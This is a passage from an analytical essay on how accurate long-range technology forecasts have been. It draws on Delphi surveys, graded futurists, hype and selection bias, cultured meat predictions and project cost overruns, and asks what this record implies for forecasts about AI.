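| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 31% | 64 | −0.8 |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 19 | −6.3 |

Across all methods, 236 of the forecast events happened, on average about one year earlier than forecast. Individual forecasts were off by about six years, but the early and late errors nearly cancelled out.

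The experts' average of −6.3 years is weaker evidence that experts are too cautious than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one study, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran at the RAND Corporation in 1964. It was a *Delphi survey*, an anonymous questionnaire that experts answer in several rounds, seeing the group's earlier answers between rounds. Some of the events the experts predicted had already happened. For example, they forecast that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they were misinterpreting such forecasts.

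The experts' success rate was also lower than the 21 percent that Mullins expected from random guessing. That figure assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A forecast *t* years ahead has a window of 1 + 0.6*t* years, so a guess succeeds with probability

(1 + 0.6*t*) / 59

Averaging this over every length from 1 to 36 years gives 21 percent. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, so averaging over lengths from 10 to 36 years would be a fairer comparison, and that gives 25 percent.

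Mullins nevertheless reports that every method beats guessing. The test behind this claim could only show whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. With 58 forecasts, a rate of 17 percent isn't clearly worse than 21 percent, but that does not make it better. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, also finds its model of random guessing unconvincing.

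The two studies disagree about how well experts predict whether something will happen. Fye and colleagues found that experts' predictions were the most likely to come true eventually, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, only a third of the events that experts predicted had happened, the lowest share in the table. A single survey from 1964 isn't enough to resolve the disagreement.

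### Forecasts that have not come true

After the exclusions, Mullins had 423 forecasts. Of these, 187 had no signed error because their events had not happened, so the averages omit them, even though they include the most overdue forecasts.

Suppose that a researcher in 2010 scores ten forecasts for 1990. Five have come true, some early and some late, with an average error of zero. The other five have not come true, so the researcher leaves them out and reports no bias. But each of those five is already at least 20 years late. The average for all ten is therefore at least

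(5 × 0 + 5 × 20) / 10 = +10 years

It also rises by another six months for every year in which none of the five comes true.

Including only a few late events would change Mullins's result. The events in the 19 expert forecasts that came true happened a combined 119 years earlier than predicted. Nearly all the experts' forecasts were for 2000 or earlier, and any of those events that still hadn't happened when Mullins reported in 2018 were at least 18 years late. Thirty-nine of the experts' forecasts had not come true, and including seven events that late would make the average event late rather than early. For all the methods together, including about 13 of the 187 would be enough if they were also due by 2000.

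Some of the 187 forecasts were not late, because more time would not have made them come true. A 1976 NASA report contains a forecast of each kind. It predicted that by 2000 engineers would be able to build life-support systems that recycled everything a large crew in space needed. Nobody had done so by 2018, so that forecast was late. The report also predicted that space missions in 2000 would need to transmit at least 30 percent less data than in 1974. That forecast was wrong about the direction of change, because the amount of data grew enormously. The Skylab space station was meant to generate about five gigabytes over its whole mission in the 1970s, while the Landsat 7 satellite, launched in 1999, generated 150 gigabytes a day.

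Mullins also did not assign a late date to forecasts that something would stay the same, such as the forecast that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000. The true average error therefore depends on how many of the 187 forecasts were late and how many were simply wrong.

Excluding the 12 events had the opposite effect. It made forecasters look less cautious, because nine of the events came earlier than forecast and only three came later. But five of the nine had happened before anyone made the forecast, which suggests that the researchers misread some of them. Adding back the other seven of the 12 would change the overall average by about a tenth of a year.

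Mullins's results are good evidence that events which do happen come earlier than forecast about as often as later. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of events that may never happen, and someone who predicts a new technology can't know in advance whether it will arrive.

### Delphi surveys and what became of them

Japan has an unusually long record of technology forecasts. Its first national Delphi survey was in 1969 (Cuhls 2016), and the government has run one about every five years since. In these surveys, experts estimate when particular developments will happen, up to 30 years ahead.

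Roughly 20 years after each of the first five surveys, experts judged which of these developments had happened. The Japanese report *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives their verdicts. In the first survey, 28 percent of the developments had fully happened, 36 percent had partly happened and 36 percent had not. In the fifth, the figures were 10, 58 and 32 percent. The share that had fully happened fell by almost two-thirds between the two surveys, while the share that had at least partly happened rose from 64 to 68 percent.

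The questions had changed too. Later surveys asked more about whether technologies would be in wide use, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often rated forecasts "partly realised". They also asked about more distant developments, and the share that experts expected relatively soon fell from 24 percent in the first survey to under 2 percent in the fifth. Some forecasts were not yet due after 20 years, so an unrealised one had not necessarily failed.

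*Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues, 2026) assessed how accurate the Japanese surveys had been about transport. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, told HSE University in Moscow that experts often err over the medium term, perhaps because it is hard to tell which of several similar technologies will succeed commercially. For example, it was hard to predict that battery-powered cars would beat hydrogen ones. A forecast that hydrogen cars would dominate may never come true, even if most drivers switch to electric cars.

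Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, checked experts' predictions about medical devices after five years. The experts had predicted developments that did not happen and missed others that did. The researchers attribute this partly to the experts' failure to think consistently about what a device should do, separately from any particular design.

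Repeating the questions changes the dates slightly. In Japan's tenth survey, experts saw the group's answers and replied again, and the median date moved for about a fifth of the topics, according to Yokoo and Koshiba in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*. The new dates tended to be two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half the topics, but experts can agree and still be wrong. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, were particularly concerned about bias from this convergence.

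### Grading the futurists

Other researchers have graded individual futurists. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended their record. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their science fiction, not for accurate predictions.

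Arb searched about a third of the three authors' non-fiction and scored the predictions with horizons of at least 30 years. Karnofsky left ambiguous results out of his success rates. The last column gives the rates with those results counted as misses.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous results | Success rate with ambiguous results as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
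| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky the most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents and books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein did badly, especially on the predictions Arb rated as difficult, of which he got one right and 16 wrong.

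These results are weak evidence about whether the predicted dates were too early or too late. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average interval from the same author's dated predictions.

The grading also relied heavily on judgement. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb's published data listed this as correct. After a reader on LessWrong objected, the person who collected the data agreed to change it to ambiguous, but the reader still thought it was a clear miss. They also disagreed about Heinlein's 1949 claim that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door" and would be "yours when you pay for it". Arb took this to mean commercial trips, while the reader thought Heinlein meant that the technology would be ready if someone funded it. Another reader suspected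 that the three authors' work had become classic partly because their ideas about the future aged well, which would make them an unusually accurate sample.

The blogger Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one of them had a poor record. He put Patrick Dixon's accuracy at 10 percent, Ray Kurzweil's at 7 percent and Michio Kaku's at 3 percent. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Luu thought the worst forecasters applied a few big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, while more accurate forecasters knew their subjects well and learned from their mistakes. He had picked the more accurate forecasters from memory, however, and admitted that this could bias the comparison.

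Graders have disagreed widely about Kurzweil's record. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the list of predictions cited for this claim and put the accuracy at 7 percent. Karnofsky describes two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Those for 2009 were rated true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

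Some of Kurzweil's predictions clearly erred by expecting progress too soon. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029. His date had slipped 18 years in 15, much faster than the predicted date for fusion has slipped. Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of rounding up. Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, when the American figure was about 0.2 years.

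Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky thinks being right about half the time is impressive if the predictions were not obvious, but he concedes there is no clear benchmark. A high score can just mean the predictions were easy. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. Even two careful graders can score the same book differently. Mullins counted 37.5 percent of the forecasts checked from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* as successes, while Richard Albright had earlier judged about 45 percent accurate.

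### Why long-range records teach so little

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from old forecasts how far Open Philanthropy could rely on its own, but concluded that he had learned little of value from them. Many were too vague to judge. A prediction in Gordon and Helmer's survey was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet made that true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's researchers found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

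Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it hard to tell whether they were overconfident. Someone who is right half the time was overconfident if they claimed to be 90 percent sure, but not if they claimed 50 percent. There is also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports an average accuracy of 0.76, about twice Mullins's success rate for technology. The military forecasters may have been better, their questions may have been easier, or the graders may have been more lenient.

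Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their work. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the forecasters nor their funders ever checked even the most prominent long-range studies he found. The comparisons between methods are also unreliable because nobody assigned the methods at random. In Mullins's data, the experts and the people extending numerical trends answered different questions in different years, so the gap in their success rates may have little to do with method.

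Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems. Tetlock asked political and economic experts for probabilities on precise questions with fixed answers, so he could compare their accuracy with chance. Some forecasts were for 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. He also asked about topics such as elections and military spending, which may be easier or harder to predict than a new technology.

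Muehlhauser thinks the ideal study would be a series of experiments in which people make many long-range forecasts using different methods, and researchers then wait at least ten years for the results.

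## Incentives to overpromise and the selection of famous failures

Nobody has run the experiments Muehlhauser had in mind, so people who argue about AI still rely mostly on famous cases such as fusion and flying cars. Those cases are a fair sample only if cautious forecasters publish their dates as readily as optimists do, and if people are as likely to remember technologies that arrived on time as ones that were late. There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

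### Promises that attract money

An inventor with an unproven technology has little to offer investors except a forecast. The study of how people use such forecasts, called the *sociology of expectations*, is the subject of a journal editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. In the thesis *Promising technology* (1993), one of the field's founding works, Van Lente argues that technological promises turn into requirements.

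Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe technological promises as developing in a cycle, which starts with a vague picture of what a technology might do. Researchers and funders work out which functions the technology would need and use them to define a project with its own budget. As the project proceeds, they revise the promise and the cycle starts again. In fusion research, for example, the promise of cheap electricity became a power target for the test reactor at Princeton. The gap between promise and results may shrink with each round, but doesn't always.

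Once people have built budgets and careers around a target, doubting it becomes risky. Joly and Le Renard (2021), who wrote about genetics and nuclear energy, observe that promises can make a new technology appear necessary and draw in many of the people whose cooperation it needs. An engineer who then questions the official date threatens colleagues' funding, but repeating it carries little risk, because if the date is missed, everyone else will have been wrong too. Promoters also have a reason to choose early dates, since investors can put off a decision about a technology said to be fifty years away but have to decide now if it is said to be five.

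The people who make the promises often face no consequences for breaking them. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point out that entrepreneurs gain as soon as their company's shares rise, whereas investors, patients and policymakers usually suffer if the technology fails years later. By then, the entrepreneurs may have moved on to something newer.

The Expectations Network's *About the network* reports that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual outcome. But the network's researchers mostly study heavily promoted fields, such as stem cells and nanotechnology, so their experience is poor evidence about technologies that nobody promoted.

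### Who is most optimistic

Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissues into people. In the early 1990s, genetic engineers hoped to stop patients' immune systems from rejecting pig organs, and one British company expected to be running clinical trials in 1996. Researchers thought that overcoming the fastest kind of rejection would remove most of the difficulty, but they then ran into other kinds. Surgeons first transplanted a genetically modified pig heart into a living patient in January 2022.

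A kidney surgeon blamed the hype about pig kidney transplants on a prominent scientist who had talked as if clinical trials would start "next week", and thought a drug company had believed him. The surgeon was still hopeful about stem cells, which he didn't expect to meet the same obstacles, because he argued that putting a pig kidney into a human went against basic biology. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and said that the need for money created pressure to hype. The two drew opposite conclusions about the next technology from the same failure. People who cite fusion in arguments about AI have the same problem, since they can't tell from the failure alone which other technologies it resembles.

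The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed the *certainty trough*, a model of who doubts a technology. Researchers are uncertain because they see how often experiments go wrong. People who use or fund their results are more confident because they don't see most of these difficulties. Opponents and rivals are also uncertain, so a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory dips in the middle.

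In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) examined a German Delphi survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, in which experts rated their own knowledge of each subject. The more they claimed to know about a subject, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those with the highest self-ratings, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributed the difference to experts being involved in their subjects and underestimating the problems of developing an innovation and getting people to adopt it.

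His result shows that some experts were more optimistic than others, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. The Austrian survey's forecasts normally covered the next 15 years, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), so in 2002 it was too early to check most of them. The experts who knew most may have had good reasons for optimism.

MacKenzie and Tichy can both be right if, as Brown and Michael suggest, the same scientist can be uncertain as a researcher and certain as an entrepreneur looking for investment. Tichy's business experts were strongly optimistic, which fits this explanation. But Delphi surveys are anonymous, so nobody could attract an investor by answering one, and at least some of the experts' optimism was probably sincere.

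### Exaggeration, sincere optimism and the boldest forecast

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks much of the error is deliberate. He calls this *strategic misrepresentation*, and argues that the promoters of a railway or bridge understate its cost because an honest figure might not win approval. In 2002 he and two colleagues reported that almost nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than forecast, and that the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. But the planning fallacy could also lead to repeated overruns without anyone lying, and we can't tell from cost records alone what the forecasters believed.

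The public can also hear dates that are too early even when forecasters are honest and, on average, unbiased. Suppose that ten experts estimate when a technology will arrive, and that their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of ten years. The earliest of the ten dates will be about 15 years too early on average. If journalists quote only the expert with the earliest date, or investors fund only the team that promises results soonest, the forecasts that reach the public will be heavily biased even though the group's forecasts as a whole are not.

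A poll avoids this problem by asking everyone. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, reports a 1973 poll in which the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 63 experts working in or around AI when AI would reach the level of an adult human. Seventeen chose 20 years or less, while 46 chose 50 years or more. So most of these experts did not expect human-level AI soon, whatever the field's enthusiasts were saying. The post treats the poll as a single data point, and one poll can't show how much published forecasts generally differ from private opinion.

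### Hype about AI

Promises about AI now reach a much wider audience than investors and research funders. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes how stories about AI and nanotechnology circulate on a massive scale in the media, and asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well. If frightening forecasts attract as much attention as hopeful ones, then warnings about AI are selected in much the same way as sales pitches. A company can use an early date for advanced AI to raise money, and a campaigner can use it to argue for urgent regulation. Critics also have an incentive to call AI a bubble, because doing so attracts readers.

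A forecaster's motives are a reason to give less weight to the forecaster's word, but they are not evidence that the technology will arrive later than forecast. If an AI company publishes test results that others can check, those results deserve the same weight as they would from anyone else.

Hype is also a poor guide to how far a technology has to go. Brown and Michael point out that the usual story, in which high hopes come first and obstacles later, is partly circular. People take high expectations as evidence that a technology is at an early stage, then use the early stage to explain the high expectations. Someone who predicts an AI crash only because excitement is high is reasoning in the same way.

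### What remains without the promoters

A *promoter forecast* is a forecast by someone who gains money, funding or standing if people believe it. Excluding these forecasts considerably changes the evidence that technologies arrive later than predicted, at least for some technologies. Every missed deadline in the earlier table on self-driving cars came from a company or one of its executives. Homi Bhabha, who promised fusion within two decades, ran India's atomic energy programme, and most of his colleagues in Geneva in 1958 were more cautious.

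Promoters' incentives do not fully explain the overestimates of nuclear capacity. The American and international agencies that made them had a duty to promote nuclear power, but energy forecasters with no such duty similarly overestimated electricity demand.

Some experts erred in the direction their incentives would discourage. People who work on solar and wind power benefit if others expect it to become cheap, yet most of the expert cost forecasts that Meng, Way and colleagues checked were too high.

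Excluding promoters' forecasts considerably weakens the evidence that technologies usually arrive late, but doesn't eliminate it. Promoters are also hard to define. Almost everyone who knows a field well gains some standing from its success, so a strict definition would count nearly every expert as a promoter. It makes more sense to score promoters and outsiders separately than to discard the promoters' forecasts.

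### Which failures people remember

Suppose 100 technologies arrived late and 100 did not. A writer who wants striking examples includes half of the late ones but only a tenth of the others. The list then contains 50 late technologies and 10 others, so 83 percent of the listed technologies were late, compared with 50 percent of all 200. Collecting more examples in the same way would not make the list more accurate.

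In general, if a share *p* of all technologies is late, and a late one is *r* times as likely to make the list, the late share of the list is

*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

Inferring the truth from the list requires knowing *r*. The table shows what a list would imply if 83 percent of its entries were late.

| How many times likelier a late technology is to make the list, *r* | True share of technologies that are late |
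|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 33% |

Nobody has measured *r*, and it may be below 1 for some kinds of technology. Fusion stays famous partly because people still want it, whereas a technology that arrives on time soon becomes ordinary. Brown and Michael note that people also commonly revise their memory of what they expected to fit what happened. But Michael Mullany found forgotten failures, such as "emergent computing", when he reviewed old hype cycles. A list drawn from memory can therefore leave out failures as well as successes.

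Famous failures also tend to be easy to picture, like flying cars and Moon bases. In the 1980s, industrial robots got far more public attention than programmable logic controllers, although the controllers arguably did more to automate factories.

The same arithmetic applies to foolish dismissals. If experts are right in 90 of 100 dismissals, but people are 50 times as likely to quote a wrong one as a right one, about 85 percent of quoted dismissals will be wrong. Setting a list of foolish dismissals against a list of late technologies does not produce a balanced sample, because both lists leave out most of the forecasts that were roughly right.

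### Scoring every forecast on a list

A researcher can avoid the bias of memory by choosing forecasts without regard to their outcomes and then scoring all of them. Funk (2017) did this for MIT's Technology Review in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. In 2001, and every year from 2003, the magazine's editors chose ten technologies they expected to have a "profound impact on the economy" soon. Funk looked up the sales, mostly for 2015, of each of the 40 technologies picked from 2001 to 2005.

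| Annual sales | Number of picks |
|---|---|
| More than $10 billion | 4 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 8 |
| Less than $1 billion | 21 |
| Too vague to score | 7 |

The four most successful picks were data mining, biometrics, distributed storage and power grid control. Funk blames the poor results partly on the editors' reliance on leading researchers, who tend to favour their own subjects. Many of the picks, such as "glycomics" and "metabolomics", sound more like academic disciplines than products. If he is right, a fixed list still reflects the bias of the people who supplied the forecasts, even though it removes the bias of memory.

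These results are good evidence that the magazine's picks rarely became big businesses within 10 to 14 years. They are weaker evidence about whether the technologies arrived later than predicted, because the editors gave no dates beyond "soon" and Funk measured only market size. Funk also had to judge what each category covered. He counted "data mining" as the whole market for big data, which made it the biggest success on the list. Natural language processing had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion, but the field later produced large language models, so that pick would do better in a new count.

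Funk also names eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine never picked, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablet computers. He found these in the business press after they had succeeded. They show that the editors missed some important technologies, but he had no matching list of technologies the editors were right to leave out.

Cultured meat, grown from animal cells, has a much larger set of dated forecasts. Dullaghan (2021), in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, collected 273 predictions, most from companies that hoped to sell it. By January 2022 he had scored 90 predictions about when cultured meat would reach the market. Ten were right, and the other 80 gave dates that were too early.

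Even some of the correct predictions were unimpressive. Cultured meat was first sold in December 2020, when a restaurant in Singapore served chicken nuggets that Eat Just produced and sold at a loss. One correct prediction was Eat Just's announcement that it would sell the nuggets that week. Another, from 2010, was that it would take "at least another five to 10 years", which is correct only if read literally. Essentially nobody who looked more than seven years ahead was right.

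Dullaghan warns that his collection did not come from a systematic search and is probably not representative. The score also leans towards pessimism, because most predictions could be scored only once their dates had passed, so the people who gave the earliest dates were the first to be found wrong. Dullaghan had originally counted 178 predictions about reaching the market. Even if all those still open in January 2022 had later come true, 80 of the 178, or 45 percent, would have been too early, which is a poor record but much better than 80 out of 90.

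Others who discussed the results offered several explanations. A former cultured meat scientist thought the core technical problems were much harder than most people knew "or would care to admit". Another reader suspected wishful thinking, because many people in the field regard factory farming as a moral catastrophe. The futurist Anders Sandberg suspected that pessimists rarely publish predictions, because they either consider the technology impossible or are too unsure to name a date.

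Independent forecasters have been more cautious than the companies. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* calls the companies' record systematically overoptimistic. But according to a comment on its forum version, two outside evaluators thought some of the choices behind the forecast were too pessimistic. It is too early to know who is right. A pessimistic forecast can also discourage funders, which makes it more likely to come true.

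### What sample would settle the dispute

The 90 scored predictions about cultured meat concern one technology, and some companies made several of them. Researchers can't use these predictions to estimate how often technologies in general are late. They would need a random sample of technologies, chosen without regard to fame or success.

Researchers could list every technology with a dated forecast in a fixed set of sources from, say, 1990, such as engineering journals, company reports and government surveys. They would then draw 100 at random and write the scoring rules before looking up what happened. With 100 technologies, the estimated share that arrived later than forecast would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 40, the number Funk studied, the margin would be about 15 points.

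For each technology, the researchers would record promoters' and outsiders' forecasts separately and compare each forecast with the date when the event it predicted happened, whether that was the first working version or wide use. They would also have to include the forecasts that had not come true. If 80 percent of the technologies arrived later than outsiders had forecast, people who expect delays would have a strong argument. If only the promoters' dates were too early, the lesson would be to discount what companies say about their own products. If outsiders' dates were too early about as often as too late, the famous failures would be a misleading sample.

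Japan's national Delphi surveys come closest to providing this sample. Their organisers fixed the questions in advance, and assessors later checked the developments whether or not they had become famous. But the published verdicts don't include the year each development happened, so someone would still have to find the dates.

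## Whether physical technologies are forecast worse than information technologies

Even a random sample of technologies would mix machines with software, and forecasters may predict one better than the other. Fusion reactors, flying cars and Moon bases, all famous forecasting failures, are physical technologies. If forecasts fail mainly for physical technologies, these failures are weak evidence that AI, which is largely software, will be delayed. Two studies of long lists of forecasts found that those about information technologies came true more often. But solar panels are also physical, and they became cheap sooner than forecast, so some other difference may separate good forecasts from bad ones.

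### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the think tank Hudson Institute listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication had come true, and less than about half in every other field.

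Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and the worst. The experts gave the highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and some of the lowest to those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

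Muehlhauser found the method reasonable but did not rescore the forecasts, so his article does not independently check the count. He compared the results with Kahn and Wiener's statement that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. Only about 45 percent of the innovations arrived in time, and even the computing forecasts fell short of 90 percent. Muehlhauser also points out that no poll of experts from the time shows which innovations already looked obvious. Companies were buying computers in 1967, so widespread business use may have been an easy forecast.

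The gap between fields could also be partly luck. A hundred forecasts across nine fields average about 11 per field. If every forecast had a 45 percent chance of coming true, there would still be about a 13 percent chance that at least one field would have nine or more correct forecasts out of 11.

Albright thinks the computing forecasts did well because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. If he is right, the accuracy of a forecast depends more on having a measurable trend than on whether the technology is physical.

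### Military forecasts for 2020

A second list makes luck a less likely explanation. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, covers 81 forecasts from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true").

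The 38 forecasts about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare had an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were right, but only 30 of the 43 physical ones. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise less than once in 200 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because many of the information forecasts describe much the same thing, such as drones and sensors sending pictures to a shared network.

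Some of the physical forecasts also contradicted each other. Two sources predicted that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, while another predicted no laser weapons on aircraft or vehicles. The sources disagreed about electromagnetic guns too. At least two of these four forecasts had to be wrong, but leaving out all four would raise the physical average only to between 0.67 and 0.72.

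The line between physical and information technologies is blurry. Kott and Perconti put weapons that fire microwave beams in the information group, as part of electronic warfare. They put unmanned tanks in the physical group, although the hard part of an unmanned tank is arguably the software.

### What the scores leave out

The Army scientists scored forecasts on whether a technology was ready and ignored whether it was widely used. They counted a forecast as true if a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in even experimental use in any technologically developed country. By that rule, a forecast of flying cars would be correct because of the Aerocar, which hardly anyone bought. The scores therefore don't measure how well the forecasts predicted deployment dates. Kott and Perconti also published in 2018, so a system finished in 2019 could have counted as a miss.

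Neither study measured whether forecasts erred toward optimism or caution. Kahn and Wiener's innovations had until 2000 to appear, so one that arrived in 1970 and one that arrived in 1999 both counted as right. Such a list can show that a forecast was too optimistic, because the innovation missed the deadline, but not that an innovation came much sooner than expected. Five of the 81 military forecasts predicted that something would not happen, for example that networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield. A wrong forecast of this kind was too cautious, but the averages combine such errors with overly optimistic ones.

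Both studies also leave out technologies that the forecasters failed to mention, which Kott and Perconti consider a profound limitation. This probably matters most for computing. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argued that anyone who extrapolated past progress from 1966 would have expected far too much from materials, transport and drugs, and too little only from electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* likewise lists mobile phones and computers as exceptions to forecasters' general optimism. So forecasters may have been right about most of the computing innovations they listed but still expected too little from computing as a whole.

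### Why some physical products improve quickly

The record of solar panels and batteries suggests a rival explanation, which is that small, standardised products improve quickly because manufacturers make them repeatedly, while large plants built on site improve slowly.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models part of this idea mathematically. In the model, a technology consists of components that each have a cost. An engineer picks one component at random and tries a new version, which also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of that component and its dependents falls.

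Suppose a new version of a component is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $1, and the present version costs 10 cents. One new version in ten will be cheaper. If an engineer has to replace three linked components at once, each costing 10 cents, only about one attempt in 220 will bring their total cost below 30 cents.

Costs in the model eventually follow an experience curve, with the number of attempts in place of cumulative output. The exponent is

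*b* = 1 / (*γd*)

where *d* is the number of components that each change affects, including the one the engineer picked, and *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With *γ* at 1, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 50 percent when *d* is 1, by 21 percent when *d* is 3 and by 7 percent when *d* is 10. The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate.

When some components are linked to more components than others are, the slowest-improving ones eventually make up most of the cost and determine how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such component, the cost may barely change for a long time and then drop suddenly, which makes it hard to forecast.

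*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) adds a second characteristic, how much builders have to adapt a product to each site or customer. A solar panel is simple and looks the same in India and Switzerland, while a nuclear plant is complex and customised. IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) explains that engineers can't easily simulate a complex plant or test it in a laboratory, and that much of what they learn from a customised one may not apply elsewhere.

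In Roberts's *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with both researchers, Schmidt suggests judging a technology's complexity by how many other parts have to change when an engineer changes one. A phone will work with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but longer blades could eventually bring down a wind turbine. Schmidt also thinks that a complicated manufacturing process can help lower costs. Making a solar module takes hundreds of steps, and each is a chance to save money, whereas making a stone axe takes about five. A factory can try out improvements continuously, while a reactor designer has to wait for the next plant.

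Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers measure complexity and customisation in different ways and have not yet classified technologies systematically. Someone who already knows that solar panels became cheap may be more inclined to call them simple.

Slow improvement also does not make a forecast wrong, since a forecaster who expects it can allow for it. Errors arise if forecasters expect similar progress from very different products. That would explain why American utilities underestimated the cost of reactors while energy modellers overestimated the cost of solar panels.

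### Cost overruns by type of project

Bent Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 projects fits this account fairly well. According to extracts from his book *How Big Things Get Done* in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, the average cost overrun was 1 percent for solar power, 120 percent for nuclear power and 238 percent for nuclear waste storage. These figures exclude inflation and compare actual costs with the estimate at the final decision to invest. The overruns would be much larger if measured against earlier estimates.

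In a separate study of energy projects, Boston University researchers found a similar average cost overrun of 102.5 percent for nuclear plants. The pv magazine article *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) describes the same contrast with solar.

Cost forecasts for information technology (IT) projects can be further off than those for physical projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the most extreme overruns. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, reports that only about 41 percent of the 5,360 IT projects went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear plants. But 18 percent of the IT projects went over by more than 50 percent, and those cost on average 453 percent more than planned.

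*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27 percent in an earlier sample of 1,471 IT projects. One project in six went over budget by an average of 200 percent, so the others came in about 8 percent under budget on average.

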